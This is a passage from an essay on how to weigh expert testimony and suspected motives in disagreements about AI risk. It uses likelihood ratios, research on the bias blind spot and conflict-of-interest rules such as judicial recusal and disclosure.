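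Testimony differs from argument because the listener has to rely on the speaker. A p(doom) given without reasons is mostly testimony. When Sonia says "20%", she gives Viktor no steps to check, so how much he should change his own estimate depends on how closely her estimates follow the real danger.

The likelihood ratio shows how much a motive can reduce the value of testimony. Wanda gives a 10% probability (not her p(doom)) to the claim that the risk from AI is high, meaning above one in five. She then hears an expert give a warning. If the expert is impartial, and would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.2 if it were low, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Wanda's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

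Another expert has strong motives to sound the alarm, and would warn with probability 0.95 if the risk were high and 0.90 if it were low. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, so a warning from this expert raises Wanda's probability that the risk is high from 10% to 10.5%. The table adds an expert with the opposite motive, and shows what Wanda should conclude if each expert, when asked, gives no warning.

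| Expert | Chance of warning if the risk is high | Chance of warning if it is low | Wanda's probability after a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Motivated to warn | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Motivated to reassure | 0.10 | 0.05 | 18% | 9.5% |

The motivated warning gives Wanda almost no evidence about the risk, because the expert would be about as likely to give it whether the risk was high or low. It would be evidence of a low risk only if the expert were more likely to warn when the risk was low than when it was high. Thaler's "Fake News" source was like that. It was always wrong, so anyone who knew a message came from it could learn the truth by believing the opposite.

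Motivated experts are most informative when they go against their motives. If the expert who nearly always warns says there is nothing to worry about, Wanda's probability should fall by almost half. If the expert who nearly always reassures people gives a warning, her probability should rise to 18%. This is why people pay attention when a developer says that AI is dangerous. But they first have to know the developer's motive, which can be disputed. Critics of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagree about whether he gains more from public calm or public fear.

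Wanda will usually be unsure whether an expert is impartial. If she thinks the expert is equally likely to be impartial or motivated to warn, the chance of a warning is the average of the two cases, which is 0.875 if the risk is high and 0.55 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so a warning should raise her estimate from 10% to about 15%. A suspicion of bias therefore justifies a discount in proportion to how well founded it is, but many people who suspect a motive ignore the speaker altogether.

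### A motive for every conclusion

Critics can nearly always find a motive for a speaker's conclusion, whatever it is. Fear can explain a low estimate from Sonia as easily as a high one. If Viktor had said 20%, Sonia could have said that developers like to believe their work will decide the fate of the world. She could also have pointed to his shares, since some critics regard talk of extinction as advertising.

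A person's motive for believing something counts against the belief only if that motive is more common among people who are wrong, or if there are signs that it affected how the person handled the evidence. Suppose a critic can think of a plausible motive for 95% of people whose estimates are too high, and for 95% of people whose estimates are about right. The likelihood ratio of finding a motive is then 1, so the critic learns nothing about Sonia's estimate by finding one for her.

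If Viktor uses the method only on opponents and discounts every parent, and Sonia likewise discounts everyone with money in AI, each will hear mainly from people who agree with them. Someone who applies it to everybody will have almost no one left to listen to, because nearly all well-informed people have a career, a reputation or a family at stake. Wanda would then be back at her prior of 10%, with only the arguments to go on.

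Psychologists have found that people apply the method unevenly. In a 2002 paper, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself the "bias blind spot". In one of their studies, Stanford students compared themselves with other students on various traits, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that people tend to overrate themselves in this way. Of the students who had rated themselves better than average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and about a quarter accepted that they might have overrated themselves. In a 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, only one of 661 American adults thought they were more biased than the average person.

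Ballantyne describes several causes of the blind spot. People judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward, which doesn't reveal their biases. They also like to think well of themselves. And they tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so anyone objective would agree with them. When an informed person disagrees, bias seems the obvious explanation. In one study he cites, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than supporters of the decision thought he was.

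In another experiment, observers read or heard detailed reports of what other people had been thinking. They believed the reports but still attributed more bias to those people than to themselves. Sonia could therefore accept all of Viktor's honest account of how he reached 1% and remain convinced that his shares were responsible.

People are more willing to admit some biases than others. Ballantyne notes that parents readily admit to being biased about their own children, perhaps because they want to be good parents at least as much as they want to be impartial. A mother may therefore say that her son affects how she thinks about AI, while a developer insists that his shares don't affect his thinking at all. This doesn't show that she is more biased than he is.

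Opposing groups also misjudge each other's motives. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges reported five studies in 2014, with 995 Israelis, 1,266 Palestinians and several hundred American Democrats and Republicans. Participants judged how much each group was motivated by love of its own side and by hatred of the other. They attributed their own group's behaviour more to love and the other group's more to hatred. These descriptions can't all be accurate, because each group described both itself and the other. Americans who could earn money for judging the other party's motives accurately showed less of this bias, so people may be able to do better when they have a reason to try.

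The debate over AI is much milder than the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, and few people in it accuse their opponents of hatred, but the same pattern may appear in a weaker form. People worried about AI often say that they are protecting humanity and that developers are chasing money, while developers say that they are curing diseases and that their critics want attention. Wanda should expect both groups to be too generous about their own motives, whatever the size of the risk.

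### Why conflict-of-interest rules work better

It would be naive never to discuss motives, though Lewis's rule might seem to recommend it. In a 2017 review of research on the funding of drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a manufacturer were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. A doctor who ignored this would prescribe some treatments too readily, even if she read every paper carefully, because she can't check how the researchers designed the trial or which results they left out.

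Medicine and the law deal with such motives without diagnosing anyone's mind. Medical journals ask all authors to declare who paid them. American federal law requires a judge to step aside if she, her spouse or a minor child in her household has a financial interest in the case, however small. Nobody has to show that the money would have swayed her, and her withdrawal implies nothing about which side should win. Ballantyne uses recusal by university deans and journal editors as a model for handling bias. If people can't be trusted to judge their own impartiality, someone else should make the decision.

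These rules would treat Sonia and Viktor differently. Viktor's shares give him an interest that most people don't have, so he shouldn't decide whether his company's model is safe enough to release. Sonia has a great deal to lose in a catastrophe, but so does nearly everyone. Judges with children similarly hear cases about air pollution, even though it affects their children as it does everyone else's. The rules concern who should make a decision, so this difference doesn't show that Sonia's estimate of 20% is closer to the truth than Viktor's 1%.

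Excluding everyone with a financial interest in AI would shut out many of the people who know most about how the systems behave, so it makes more sense to let them supply evidence and have others judge it. Disclosure on its own can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the guesses were too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI executive who discloses his shares may likewise feel freer to give estimates that serve his interests.

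A declaration that everyone has to make is at least less insulting than a personal accusation. Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found in 2008 that people who see their opponents as biased favour more aggressive ways of dealing with them, and that the opponents then see this aggression as a sign of bias. Each side can make the other more suspicious without anyone learning anything about the original question. The accusation may also create a new motive for keeping the belief. Once Viktor has told Sonia that her 20% estimate is really about her son, lowering it would look like admitting he was right.
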